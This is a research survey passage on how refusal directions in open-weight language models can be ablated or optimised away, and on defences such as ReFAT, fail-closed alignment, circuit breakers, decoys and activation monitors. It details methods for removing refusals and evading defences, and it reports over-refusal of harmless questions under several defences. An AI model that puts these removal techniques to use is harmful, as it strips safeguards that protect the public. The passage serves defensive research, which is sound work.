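In a separate test, the overlap was lopsided. A classifier trained to tell refused from answerable safety prompts was right 85% to 86% of the time on the knowledge prompts. One trained on the knowledge prompts was right only 60% to 63% of the time on the safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%. Signals specific to each kind of refusal appeared mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then determines the reason. This would help explain the results in the table, since cancelling a safety direction would remove only the shared part of a knowledge refusal.

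However, they did not cancel the directions and count the remaining refusals, so we can learn little about resistance from their study. They also started from instruction-tuned models that already refused, so their protocol added to the models' earlier training rather than replacing it. The similarity between the two directions was already 0.71 to 0.79 before the new training. Starting from base models, as Nguyen and colleagues did, would have removed the developers' post-training from the comparison, though not their pretraining.

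### When the estimate is poor

The clearest evidence that a refusal can look resistant because of the test comes from estimating a different direction in the same model, with its weights unchanged. Joad and colleagues tested directions from each of the eleven sets on 227 prompts that Gemma refused. None removed more than about 14% of the refusals, and one removed 1.8%. They then estimated another direction, using different prompts from the public collection that had produced the 1.8% result. Cancelling this direction removed 75.8% of the refusals.

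Ordinary checks would not have exposed the weaker estimate. Directions recalculated from new samples of that collection had an average similarity of 0.98, so an estimate can be highly repeatable and still be poor for this purpose. Adding any of the eleven directions also made Gemma refuse almost everything, but this does not show that the model needs that direction to refuse.

The random choice of prompts can also affect the result. In Qwen, five estimates that differed only in which prompts the researchers drew removed between 17% and 64% of refusals. A study that reports one estimate per model could have found a figure anywhere in that range.

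Side effects can also distort the test. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially from the Qwen 2.5 family, most directions calculated from averages disturbed other behaviour too much to be usable. A tester who rejects these directions may have only weak ones left, and the model will then seem to have kept its refusals.

### When the rest of the model compensates

Even a well-estimated direction may have less effect than expected, because later parts of the model can offset the change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) documented this in a study of how models recall facts. When the researchers knocked out one attention layer, another attention layer had a larger effect on the answer, and the effects of MLPs shrank. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. If the direct effect of knocking out a layer were a 10-point drop in the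 correct answer's score, the final score would fall by only about 3 points.

Researchers disagree about how this happens. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), traced part of the compensation to a few neurons in the final MLP layer. They took slight changes in many other neurons as a sign of additional mechanisms. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single explanation. In their account, some components constantly counteract others, and when an ablation removes the signal being counteracted, the counteracting effect disappears too, without anything switching on in response to the damage.

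Suppose that one component adds 6 points to a model's tendency to refuse, and a later component responds to it by subtracting 2. Together they contribute 4. Cancelling the first component removes its 6 points, but it also removes the second component's reason to subtract 2, so the total falls by 4 instead of 6. Ahmad and colleagues describe the later component's contribution as

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

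where λ is 1 when the earlier signal is intact and 0 when it is gone, and *a* is what the later component contributes without that signal. A negative γ makes it a counterweight. In the example, *a* = 0 and γ = −2.

The experiment used four chat models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components that the earlier signal could reach, 68 responded to it in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. The base versions of the models showed the same response, so chat training did not create it. If refusal works similarly, a small drop in refusals could partly reflect counterweights that predate safety training, and a tester could mistake their effect for the benefit of a better recipe.

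Ahmad and colleagues did not study refusal. The nearest evidence is a 2026 study by Prakash and colleagues, which Joad and colleagues cite. It found refusal features that stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier ones. This seems more like a backup mechanism turning on than an opposing mechanism turning off, so the explanation that holds for true and false statements may not apply to refusal.

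Architecture can produce a similar result without compensation. Some models rescale a layer's output before adding it to the activations. Suppose the refusal direction is (3, 4) and an intervention leaves a layer's output at (4, −3), at right angles to it. If the model then doubles the first number, the output becomes (8, −3), which again has a component of 2.4 along the refusal direction. The same intervention would have worked fully in a model without that rescaling, even if both models had learned from identical refusal examples.

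### Can the recipe alone decide?

Gemma's refusals were harder to remove than Qwen's with one of the directions that Joad and colleagues tried, and easier with another. Each result is a percentage of the prompts that the model refused at the start, so unequal starting rates do not explain the reversal. If the training recipe alone decided how hard refusals are to remove, the order would be the same whichever method a tester used.

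| Direction cancelled | Gemma: remaining refusal | Qwen: remaining refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated from one category of harmful prompts | 86% | 52% |
| Estimated from several categories (average of five estimates) | 21% | 49% |

Gemma has 34 points more remaining refusal than Qwen with the first direction and about 28 points less with the second. Only the researchers' method of estimating the direction differed between the rows. Because the order of the models reverses, no change of scale can remove this interaction. The method matters for newer models too. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer releases and found that whether the newer one resisted removal depended on the pair of models, the method and the effort allowed.

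Training may still explain why Gemma and Qwen, which come from different companies, respond so differently to the two directions. On Labunets's account of varied openings, a recipe that spreads refusal over more directions should likewise help most against methods that cancel only one. A recipe can therefore matter a great deal without giving a model a fixed level of resistance. For example, the ranking of the six safety-pretraining variants might change under a method other than the one Agnihotri and colleagues used.

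## Can a model be trained to keep refusing when one direction is removed?

If a model's refusals depend on one direction, a developer can remove that direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Several defences since 2024 work this way. They change the activations directly, whereas *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* suggests varying the opening words of refusals as an indirect way to spread refusal across more directions. These defences also give direct evidence about training recipes, because researchers start from one model, change its training and measure how many refusals remain. A defence tested only against the intervention used in its training may still fail against others.

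### Training with the direction cancelled

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced a method called ReFAT. They had noticed that jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into answering harmful requests, seem to work by weakening the refusal direction. In three chat models, four kinds of jailbreak all shifted the activations away from that direction. When the researchers restored the missing part, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Cancelling the direction during training could therefore simulate many attacks.

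ReFAT fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations, plus 150 harmless questions that sound harmful. For a random share of the harmful requests, it cancels the refusal direction while the model learns to produce the refusal. Training keeps changing the activations, so ReFAT recalculates the direction every few steps. It cancels the direction only during training, not when the finished model is used.

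Yu and colleagues also trained a control for each ReFAT model on the same data, without cancelling any direction. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to harmful answers.

| Model | Training | Before cancellation | After cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 10.4% | 53.3% |
| | Control | 4.9% | 50.8% |
| | ReFAT | 7.6% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 41.1% | 85.6% |
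| | Control | 13.5% | 70.0% |
| | ReFAT | 5.8% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | Original | 28.7% | 92.8% |
| | Control | 5.1% | 44.2% |
| | ReFAT | 5.2% | 18.8% |

After cancellation, the ReFAT models' rate of harmful answers was 25 to 49 percentage points lower than their controls'. The Gemma pair gives the cleanest comparison, because both models started at about 5%. With 400 test prompts, the margin of sampling error on its 25-point gap is about 6 points. Additional ordinary refusal training hardly helped Llama. The main results don't include variation between training runs, but chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain similar gaps in three models from three companies.

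The defence did little harm to the models' other abilities. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.7 points in Llama and Mistral and rose by 0.4 in Gemma. Mistral answered 88.4% of harmless questions that sound harmful, down from 92.4% originally, but its control also answered 88.4%, so the cancellation did not cause the drop.

ReFAT also made models more resistant to jailbreaks that were not used in training. In one kind, a second model keeps rewriting a request until it gets an answer. ReFAT cut the rate of harmful answers to these jailbreaks from 29.9% to 11.5% in Llama and from 69.7% to 21.8% in Mistral. The jailbreaks that still worked often pushed the model into another language or slang, which the harmless prompts used to find the refusal direction did not cover. However, Yu and colleagues tested only one kind of direct change to the activations, the kind they had used in training.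 Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison of defences because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

They did test DeepRefusal, a related defence from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). DeepRefusal calculates one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. Xie and colleagues tried recalculating it, as ReFAT does, but the results were too unstable. They cancel the direction at randomly chosen layers and word positions, so that the model has to recover from damage in many places. Some training examples also start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, to counter the shallow alignment that Qi and colleagues described. Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal cut the success of six attacks by about 95% across four model families.

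Coalson and Hong cancelled two directions in each DeepRefusal model, one at a time. One was the usual difference between average activations, the kind that DeepRefusal cancels in training. The other came from the optimisation method of Wollschläger and colleagues. In Gemma-2-2B, cancelling the averaged direction produced no harmful answers, while cancelling the optimised one made 22% of answers harmful. Llama-3-8B had a similar gap, at 16% and 37.5%. Llama-2-7B had almost no gap, and Gemma-2-9B gave slightly fewer harmful answers when the optimised direction was cancelled. All these rates are far below those for the original models, so DeepRefusal made refusals harder to remove. But in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, part of the benefit was specific to the direction cancelled in training.

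DeepRefusal also made models refuse too much. Of 50 harmless questions that sound harmful, Gemma-2-2B answered 98% originally and 34% with DeepRefusal. Coalson and Hong were comparing DeepRefusal with their own defence, though they used models or code released by DeepRefusal's developers. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that another defence simulating ablation gave only partial protection. In the best of three cases, harmful answers fell from 93% to 49%.

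### Fail-closed alignment

In engineering, a fail-closed system denies access when part of it breaks, like a door that stays locked in a power cut. Coalson and Hong argue that refusal in most models is fail-open, because losing one direction is enough to let harmful answers through. Other directions may also carry refusal, but they do not take over when the main one is gone. Their method tries to build working backups by repeating four steps:

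1. Find a direction that the model's refusals currently depend on.
2. Cancel it, together with every direction found in earlier rounds, whenever the model processes a harmful prompt.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse those prompts anyway, and to keep answering harmless prompts as it did before.
4. Start again with the new model.

To cancel several directions at once, the method collects arrows of length 1, at right angles to each other, that together cover all the directions found so far. With these arrows as the columns of a matrix *Q*, an activation *h* becomes

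$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

Suppose an activation is (2, 3, 6), the first round finds a refusal direction along the first number, and the second round finds one along the second number. The activation becomes (0, 3, 6) in round one and (0, 0, 6) in round two, so the model has to base its refusals on the third number. If round two removed only the newest direction, the activation would be (2, 0, 6), and the model could go back to relying on the first number.

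The quantity that training reduces has two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\left[-\sum_t \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\, \text{cancelled})\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\text{original}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\right)\right]$$

The first part falls as each token *y<sub>t</sub>* of the refusal becomes more likely while the directions are cancelled. The second part is 0 when the new model gives the same probabilities as the original on harmless prompts, with no directions cancelled. λ sets the balance between the two parts, and Coalson and Hong used 1. Gemma-2-2B trained without the second part (λ = 0) complied with only 40.8% of harmless prompts. Trained with λ = 2, it complied with 94.5%, and the success rate of jailbreaks rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

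The refusals in the training data came from the original model. Refusals and answers from other sources worked less well, perhaps because the model also had to learn an unfamiliar style.

Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds on each of five models and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate test prompts. They then tried six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives each model's average share of harmful answers across the six, and the share of 50 harmless but harmful-sounding questions that it answered.

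| Model | Harmful answers: original | Harmful answers: fail-closed | Harmless questions answered: original | Harmless questions answered: fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Across the five models, harmful answers averaged 1.6%, and the reductions ranged from 90.3% to 97.3%. Average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell by only about half a point.

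The paper's headline figure of 88.5% compliance on harmless prompts averages two very different results. The models answered 97.5% of ordinary requests but only 79.6% of harmless questions that sound harmful, down from 92.4% before training. Most of this drop was in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On IBM's newer Granite-4.1-8B, the method reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks from 46.0% to 1.9%, and the model answered all the harmful-sounding questions. DeepRefusal did slightly better against the jailbreaks, at 0.7%, but answered only 38% of those questions.

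### Cancelling several directions in the finished model

Labunets left open whether a model that keeps refusing when one direction is cancelled would still refuse when several are. Coalson and Hong tested this on the finished Llama-3-8B. Cancelling all ten directions from its training at once raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. They also trained a comparison model with only the newest direction cancelled in each round. Cancelling its ten directions at once raised its share of harmful answers to 97%.

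Both models learned ten directions, and several in each model could trigger refusal when added to the activations for harmless prompts. Only the model trained with all the earlier directions removed could still refuse without them. Having many refusal directions is therefore not enough to make refusals hard to remove, because the model also has to be able to refuse without most of them.

The model had already learned to refuse without those ten directions, but someone who holds the weights can look for new ones. Coalson and Hong used optimisation to find a single new direction in the finished Llama-3-8B. When they cancelled it, 17% of the model's answers were harmful, more than when they cancelled all ten directions from training. They do not report cancelling several new directions together, which would be a harder test.

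In the same test, the other three models gave harmful answers much less often. After a new direction was cancelled, the fail-closed versions of Llama-2-7B and the two Gemma models did so at most 1.5% of the time. The Llama-3-8B results are still useful for comparing defences, because the original model lost nearly all its refusals.

| Llama-3-8B version | Harmful answers, averaged direction cancelled | Harmful answers, optimised direction cancelled | Harmful-sounding questions answered |
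|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.0% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Refusal training with recovery examples | 2.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0.0% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Latent adversarial training | 51.5% | 23.5% | 60% |
| DeepRefusal | 16.0% | 37.5% | 70% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 0.0% | 17.0% | 92% |

Two other defences held up about as well as fail-closed alignment, though neither cancels a refusal direction during training. One trains on recovery examples, which begin with harmful text and then refuse. The other, continuous adversarial training, disturbs the numbers that represent the prompt. But both models also refused about three quarters or more of the harmless questions that sound harmful, and a model that refuses so readily may keep refusing under almost any intervention. Fail-closed alignment was the only defence in the table that had a low rate of harmful answers without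 refusing so many of these harmless questions.

Coalson and Hong also checked how many of the ten directions were still in use at the end of training. In each of the three models they examined, seven or eight were more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. When added one at a time, four to six of the ten made a model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests, but only two or three made it refuse more than 90%. In Llama-3-8B, the last five directions were barely active. Coalson and Hong think the later rounds may have taught the model to refuse in ways that no single direction can represent. If so, cancelling directions would be a poor way to measure how much of its refusal remains.

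### Defences that do not practise cancellation

Some recipes make refusals harder to remove without simulating the removal during training. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes models on extended refusals, which justify the decision at length instead of declining in a sentence or two. Cancelling the refusal direction lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in the original models, in one case to 13.6%, but the rates stayed above 90% in the models trained on extended refusals.

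Training on extended refusals lowered general-knowledge scores by 0.5% to 1.3% before the intervention. The intervention then reduced these models' general ability more than it reduced the originals', and none of them remained fully coherent. The paper's explanation is that longer refusals spread refusal behaviour across activations that the model also uses for other things. Labunets's argument about opening words would explain this only if the extended refusals also begin in more varied ways. The loss of coherence makes the altered models less useful to whoever altered them, but it also makes their refusal rates harder to interpret.

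The disturbances in latent adversarial training do not target a particular refusal direction. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* found that a Llama-2-7B model trained this way was better at resisting refusal directions taken from other models but worse at resisting its own. A test using only other models' directions would therefore have made the defence look successful. The defence's effect also varies between models. In Coalson and Hong's tests, cancelling the model's own averaged direction produced 56.5% harmful answers in Gemma-2-2B and none in Gemma-2-9B.

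A third approach, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), trains on jailbreaks. It keeps a collection of attack prompts and updates some of them as the model learns to refuse. R2D2 needs far more computing than ReFAT, with 2,566 runs of the model per training step compared with 1.5. Yu and colleagues found that R2D2 gave some protection against direction ablation, although it does not train against ablation. After ablation, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers 44.6% of the time with R2D2, 70.0% with ordinary refusal training and 21.1% with ReFAT.

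In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the base version of Mistral-7B through R2D2 training. At each checkpoint, they looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without much changing the model's behaviour on safe prompts. They also tested each checkpoint against two sets of jailbreaks, one fixed in advance and one written for that checkpoint.

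| Training step | Harmful answers, fixed jailbreaks | Harmful answers, new jailbreaks | Harmless questions refused | Where the best direction was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% | Late layer |
| 100 | 0% | Not tested | 100% | Late layer |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | Early layer |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | Early layer |

The perfect scores at step 50 are misleading because the model was refusing everything, and it gave no useful answers to 60 ordinary requests. As it became more useful, jailbreaks began to work again, and new ones worked much better than the fixed set. Testing with only the fixed set would have made the finished model look more than twice as safe as it was.

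Between steps 100 and 250, the best direction moved from a late layer to an early one, but the activations did not spread over more directions. Their effective rank, a measure of spread similar to the stable rank, stayed at about 1.24, where 1 would mean a single line. R2D2 therefore seems to have moved the point from which refusal could be controlled, but not to have added backup directions.

The move itself probably didn't protect the model. Lan and colleagues also trained a copy of Mistral-7B with ordinary SFT, and its best direction moved to an early layer sooner, by step 50, but the fixed jailbreaks still worked more than half the time. Directions in the late layers could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones after the move, but cancelling them disturbed the model's other answers too much to meet the researchers' criterion.

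Removing three of the early directions at step 500 unexpectedly made the model refuse nearly everything. Refusals of harmless questions rose from 22.8% to 96.8%, harmful answers fell from 25% to 0%, and clearly helpful answers to ordinary requests fell from 25% to about 3%. At step 50, the same kind of intervention ended all refusals of harmless questions, but every answer in the check of ordinary requests was empty or nonsensical, so the absence of refusals did not mean the model had become helpful again.

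These results come from one base model and one random seed, so R2D2 may change refusal differently in other models. But they show that adversarial training can change where and how refusal works without making it depend on more directions.

### Interventions outside the training

Coalson and Hong tested their models against several interventions that fail-closed training does not simulate. One switched off individual neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for harmless ones. In three of the four original models, this raised the rate of unsafe answers to at least 85% while reducing general accuracy by less than 8%. None of the fail-closed models passed 85% until it had lost about 19% of its accuracy. Fail-closed training therefore gave some resistance to a different kind of removal as well. The researchers judged these answers only by their opening words, so the true rates of harmful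 answers may be lower for both groups of models.

The protection carried over less well to attacks that make a model continue an answer that already begins by agreeing to the request. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the fail-closed Llama-3-8B still gave them at least 83.5% of the time. The same model gave harmful answers only 1% of the time with ten directions cancelled. On Gemma-2-9B, a jailbreak that reverses the order of the words in a request still worked 21.5% of the time after fail-closed training, down from 82%.

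None of these defences has been shown to withstand fine-tuning on harmful examples, which overcame SafeLM's safety pretraining. Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning from the scope of DeepRefusal, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Coalson and Hong include it in their main experiments. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could undo both the original refusal mechanism and the backups that training built.

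## What can defences based on internal representations promise once weights are public?

A representation-based defence works by shaping or reading a model's activations, and it can't rely on keeping them secret once the weights are public. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can read or change every activation. Activations are also called hidden states, but "hidden" only means that they lie between the model's input and its output, where the user of a chat service doesn't see them.

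Who runs the model also matters. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over where the model runs. Refusal training and the choice of training data need no such control after release, because their effects are in the weights. Content filters, monitors and access limits work only while whoever runs the model keeps them in place.

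Only some representation-based defences are built into the weights. Circuit breakers and disguised refusal directions change the weights, as ReFAT and fail-closed alignment do, so a downloaded copy has them. An activation monitor is a separate program that the new owner can leave out.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are for cases where refusal training has failed and the model has begun a harmful answer. The method in Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trains a model on two sets of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. It compares the new model's activations with the original's, and training reduces

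$$L = c_1 \max\bigl(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\bigr) + c_2 \,\|h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}\|$$

The first term applies to harmful answers and the second to text that the model should handle as before. Suppose the original activation for a harmful answer is (3, 4). If the new one is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.96 and training keeps moving the activations apart. If it is (4, −3), the two are at right angles, so the first term is 0 and stops moving them. The model can then no longer continue the harmful answer in the usual way, so it tends to produce nonsense or a refusal.

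Zou and colleagues tested plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of general ability. One of the attacks altered the activations directly, and its success rate in Llama fell from 91.2% to 8.7%. But refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama. Protection was best for kinds of harm close to those in the harmful training examples.

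Later tests show that the benefit depends heavily on the model. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) measured harmful answers after a standard form of direction ablation.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | Harmful answers: with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.1% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 6.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% |
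| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% |

The Yi model with circuit breakers answered no harmful requests after ablation. This is probably because it was writing broken text, not because it was refusing, since it had answered 50.3% of them before any ablation, up from 27.0% in the original model.

Two other papers also found little or no benefit in Gemma or Qwen models. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) found that circuit breakers made almost no difference to Gemma-2-9B's refusals after ablation. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found the same for Qwen2.5-7B, where average harm scores were 0.797 with circuit breakers and 0.801 without. All three papers propose rival defences, so the researchers had less reason to optimise circuit breakers. Muhamed and colleagues tried only three to five settings for each defence on each non-Llama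 model. But a defence that needs careful tuning for each model can't be assumed to work on a new one.

Circuit breakers stay in the weights when someone downloads a model, but fine-tuning may undo their protection. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress a model's knowledge of risky biology. The protection quickly wore off when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

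### Disguising the refusal direction

Direction ablation depends on a good estimate of the refusal direction. Some recent defences try to make that estimate less accurate without changing the refusals themselves.

Truong's method edits the parts of the model that write the refusal signal into the activations, so that they write a random substitute, or alias. It then edits later parts to respond to the alias as they did to the original signal. The aliases raised Llama-3-8B's refusal score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8 (higher means more refusal). Gemma-2-9B's score rose from −16.0 to −1.3 but stayed negative. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by only 1.4 points in Llama, but from 56.2% to 33.6% in Gemma.

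Muhamed and colleagues add a decoy. They reuse a few neurons that contribute little to the model, so that harmful prompts trigger a large signal at right angles to refusal. Someone who compares average activations then finds mostly the decoy. For a single estimated direction, the overlap with refusal is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{length of the refusal part of the difference}}{\text{length of the whole difference}}$$

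If the refusal part has length 3 and the decoy has length 4, the whole difference has length 5 and the overlap is 0.6. With a decoy of length 40, the overlap is about 0.07. A small overlap doesn't prove that the model will go on refusing, so Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether it does. In Llama-3-8B, the decoy cut the rate of harmful answers after standard ablation from 85.1% to 1.8%, and the rate was below 10% in all six model families. The method takes about two minutes on one processor, compared with one to fifteen hours for the defences that retrain the model.

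The protection was much weaker when they re-estimated the direction several times on the defended Llama. At worst, 65% of answers were harmful, even though they used a version with more varied decoys for this test. Circuit breakers allowed 75% harmful answers, up from 1.1% under standard ablation, and the best of the retrained defences allowed 58%.

Adding more decoys doesn't simply solve this, because it leaves less strength for each one. If the decoys' total strength is limited to *B* and a defender divides it equally among *k* directions, each has a strength of only *B*/√*k*. With four groups of decoys instead of one, harmful answers rose from 10% to 27% when the test cancelled one direction but fell from 5% to 2% when it cancelled sixteen, so the defender has to guess how many directions an attacker will cancel.

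Brugere and colleagues train the model so that harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. Their measure of separation is

$$d = \frac{(\text{harmful average} - \text{harmless average})^2}{\text{harmful variance} + \text{harmless variance}}$$

In the earlier two-number example of the refusal direction, the harmful prompts were at 6.4 and 6.0 along the arrow and the harmless ones at 1.4 and 1.0. The averages are 5 apart and each variance is 0.04, so *d* = 25/0.08, or about 313. If training moved the averages to within 0.5 of each other and raised both variances to 1, *d* would be 0.125. The training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts, so the model has to base its refusals on something that this direction doesn't capture.

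In Qwen2.5-7B, the defence reduced the average harm score after standard ablation from 0.801 to 0.052. The highest average across the study's five kinds of attack was 0.171. Most of these attacks estimated the direction from prompts that largely overlapped with the defence's training data, though Brugere and colleagues report that the defence also held with a separate collection. They did not test attacks that use optimisation to find a new direction on the defended model, and they call the method "not an impossibility result".

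All three disguises also work only if the unprotected weights stay private. Truong recommends the alias method only before a model's first release, since anyone with the original can ignore the protected version. The original Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in these experiments are already public, so the results are mainly evidence about future releases. None of the three papers includes fine-tuning on harmful examples in its main tests, and a defence against one kind of change may not work against another.

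### Monitors that read activations

A monitor leaves the model alone and watches its activations while it runs. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a particular kind of content. The simplest kind computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

from the activation *h*, with *w* and *b* learned from labelled examples, and raises an alarm when *s* passes a threshold. Probes are cheap because the model has already computed *h*. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, they avoid running a second language model over the whole text.

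Zou and colleagues tried probes as an alternative to circuit breakers. Their system checked every token of an answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if the probe flagged one. In Mistral-7B, a small neural network used as a probe cut the average rate of harmful answers in five tests from 80.6% to 14.3%, while circuit breakers cut it to 11.2%. In Llama-3-8B, the probe cut the rate from 32.6% to 6.8%, and circuit breakers cut it to 3.1%. The attackers did not know about the probe, so its figures may be too favourable.

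A probe with a high average score can still raise mostly false alarms. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, a probe that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones in a million conversations. The paper recommends using probes as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute on whatever they flag. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats claims about alarms as needing a separate test from the probe's scores, and notes that monitors can become outdated when the model changes.

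A company that hosts an open-weight model can use a monitor just as the developer of a closed model can. It should test the monitor again after fine-tuning the model. It should also be careful about combining the monitor with training that makes harmful and harmless activations overlap, because the overlap could make them harder for a probe to tell apart, though Brugere and colleagues reduce the separation only along estimated refusal directions.

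### Safeguards that do not rest on refusal

If a model has never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals should be less useful. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on risky biology. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more selective version used a classifier to retain harmless documents in a later stage of the data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

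The filtered models did much worse on questions about risky biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on biology texts for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues say people can consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not a lot of fine-tuning, and suggest that the real obstacle would be getting good data. Their questions came from a benchmark covering biology, chemistry and computer security, which cost more than $200,000 to build, including its training texts.

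The filtered models still did well when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Adding circuit breakers made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. These results come from multiple-choice questions about one subject, and the models had not been trained as assistants.

This success seems to conflict with the results from Maini and colleagues, where filtering alone didn't help. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of them. A tendency to be toxic or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts, so filtering does little about it. Filtering may have limits even for knowledge, since the filtered models that Li and colleagues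 trained could work out harmful answers from harmless facts.

Developers have to filter training data before pretraining, so they can't add filtering to a finished model, but every copy of the weights carries its effects. A hosting provider can introduce access controls at any time, such as limiting how many requests a user makes or closing an account, but these don't affect copies of the model elsewhere. A provider can combine the two on its own machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it is working for trusted users.

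### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, measure how much depends on a model's refusals. They multiply its accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects by the share of dangerous requests it complies with, and call the product its effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the change in this product when somebody removes the safeguards:

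$$\text{gap} = (\text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance})_{\text{without}} - (\text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance})_{\text{with}}$$

In the Llama-3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Suppose that both models complied with 4% of dangerous requests with their safeguards in place and 90% once these were removed. The small model's effective capability would rise from 0.02 to 0.50, and the large model's from 0.03 to 0.77. The two would look almost equally safe with their safeguards in place, but the gap between effective capability with and without safeguards would be 0.47 for the small model and 0.73 for the large one.

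Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while some altered ones complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed. The gap between original and altered models grew with model size in both Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5. FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only*, reports the same trend for chemistry in Llama-3.

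The product is only a rough measure. The questions used to measure accuracy are harmless in themselves, and a model may be less accurate on dangerous ones. Guessing among four options also scores 25%, so a model without the relevant knowledge would not get a zero. The study covers two model families with ordinary safety training, so it doesn't show how wide the gap would be in a model with one of the defences described above.

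In the formula, training that makes refusals harder to remove lowers compliance after tampering, and filtering lowers accuracy. As models become more accurate, each lost refusal reveals more correct information, so developers who rely only on refusal need it to withstand more tampering.

### What a release test should report

Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If a model's resistance to refusal removal depends partly on its training recipe, developers can improve it and should measure it for every checkpoint they publish. In OLMo 2 1B, for example, ablation removed many more refusals from the DPO checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint. If resistance also depends on the removal method, neither a single test nor a defence fitted to one way of estimating the refusal direction gives general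 assurance.

A sound test would measure the refusal rate before any intervention. Muhamed and colleagues found that standard ablation raised the rate of harmful answers from about 4% to 85% in the undefended Llama-3-8B, and from 41% to 86% in the undefended Mistral-7B.

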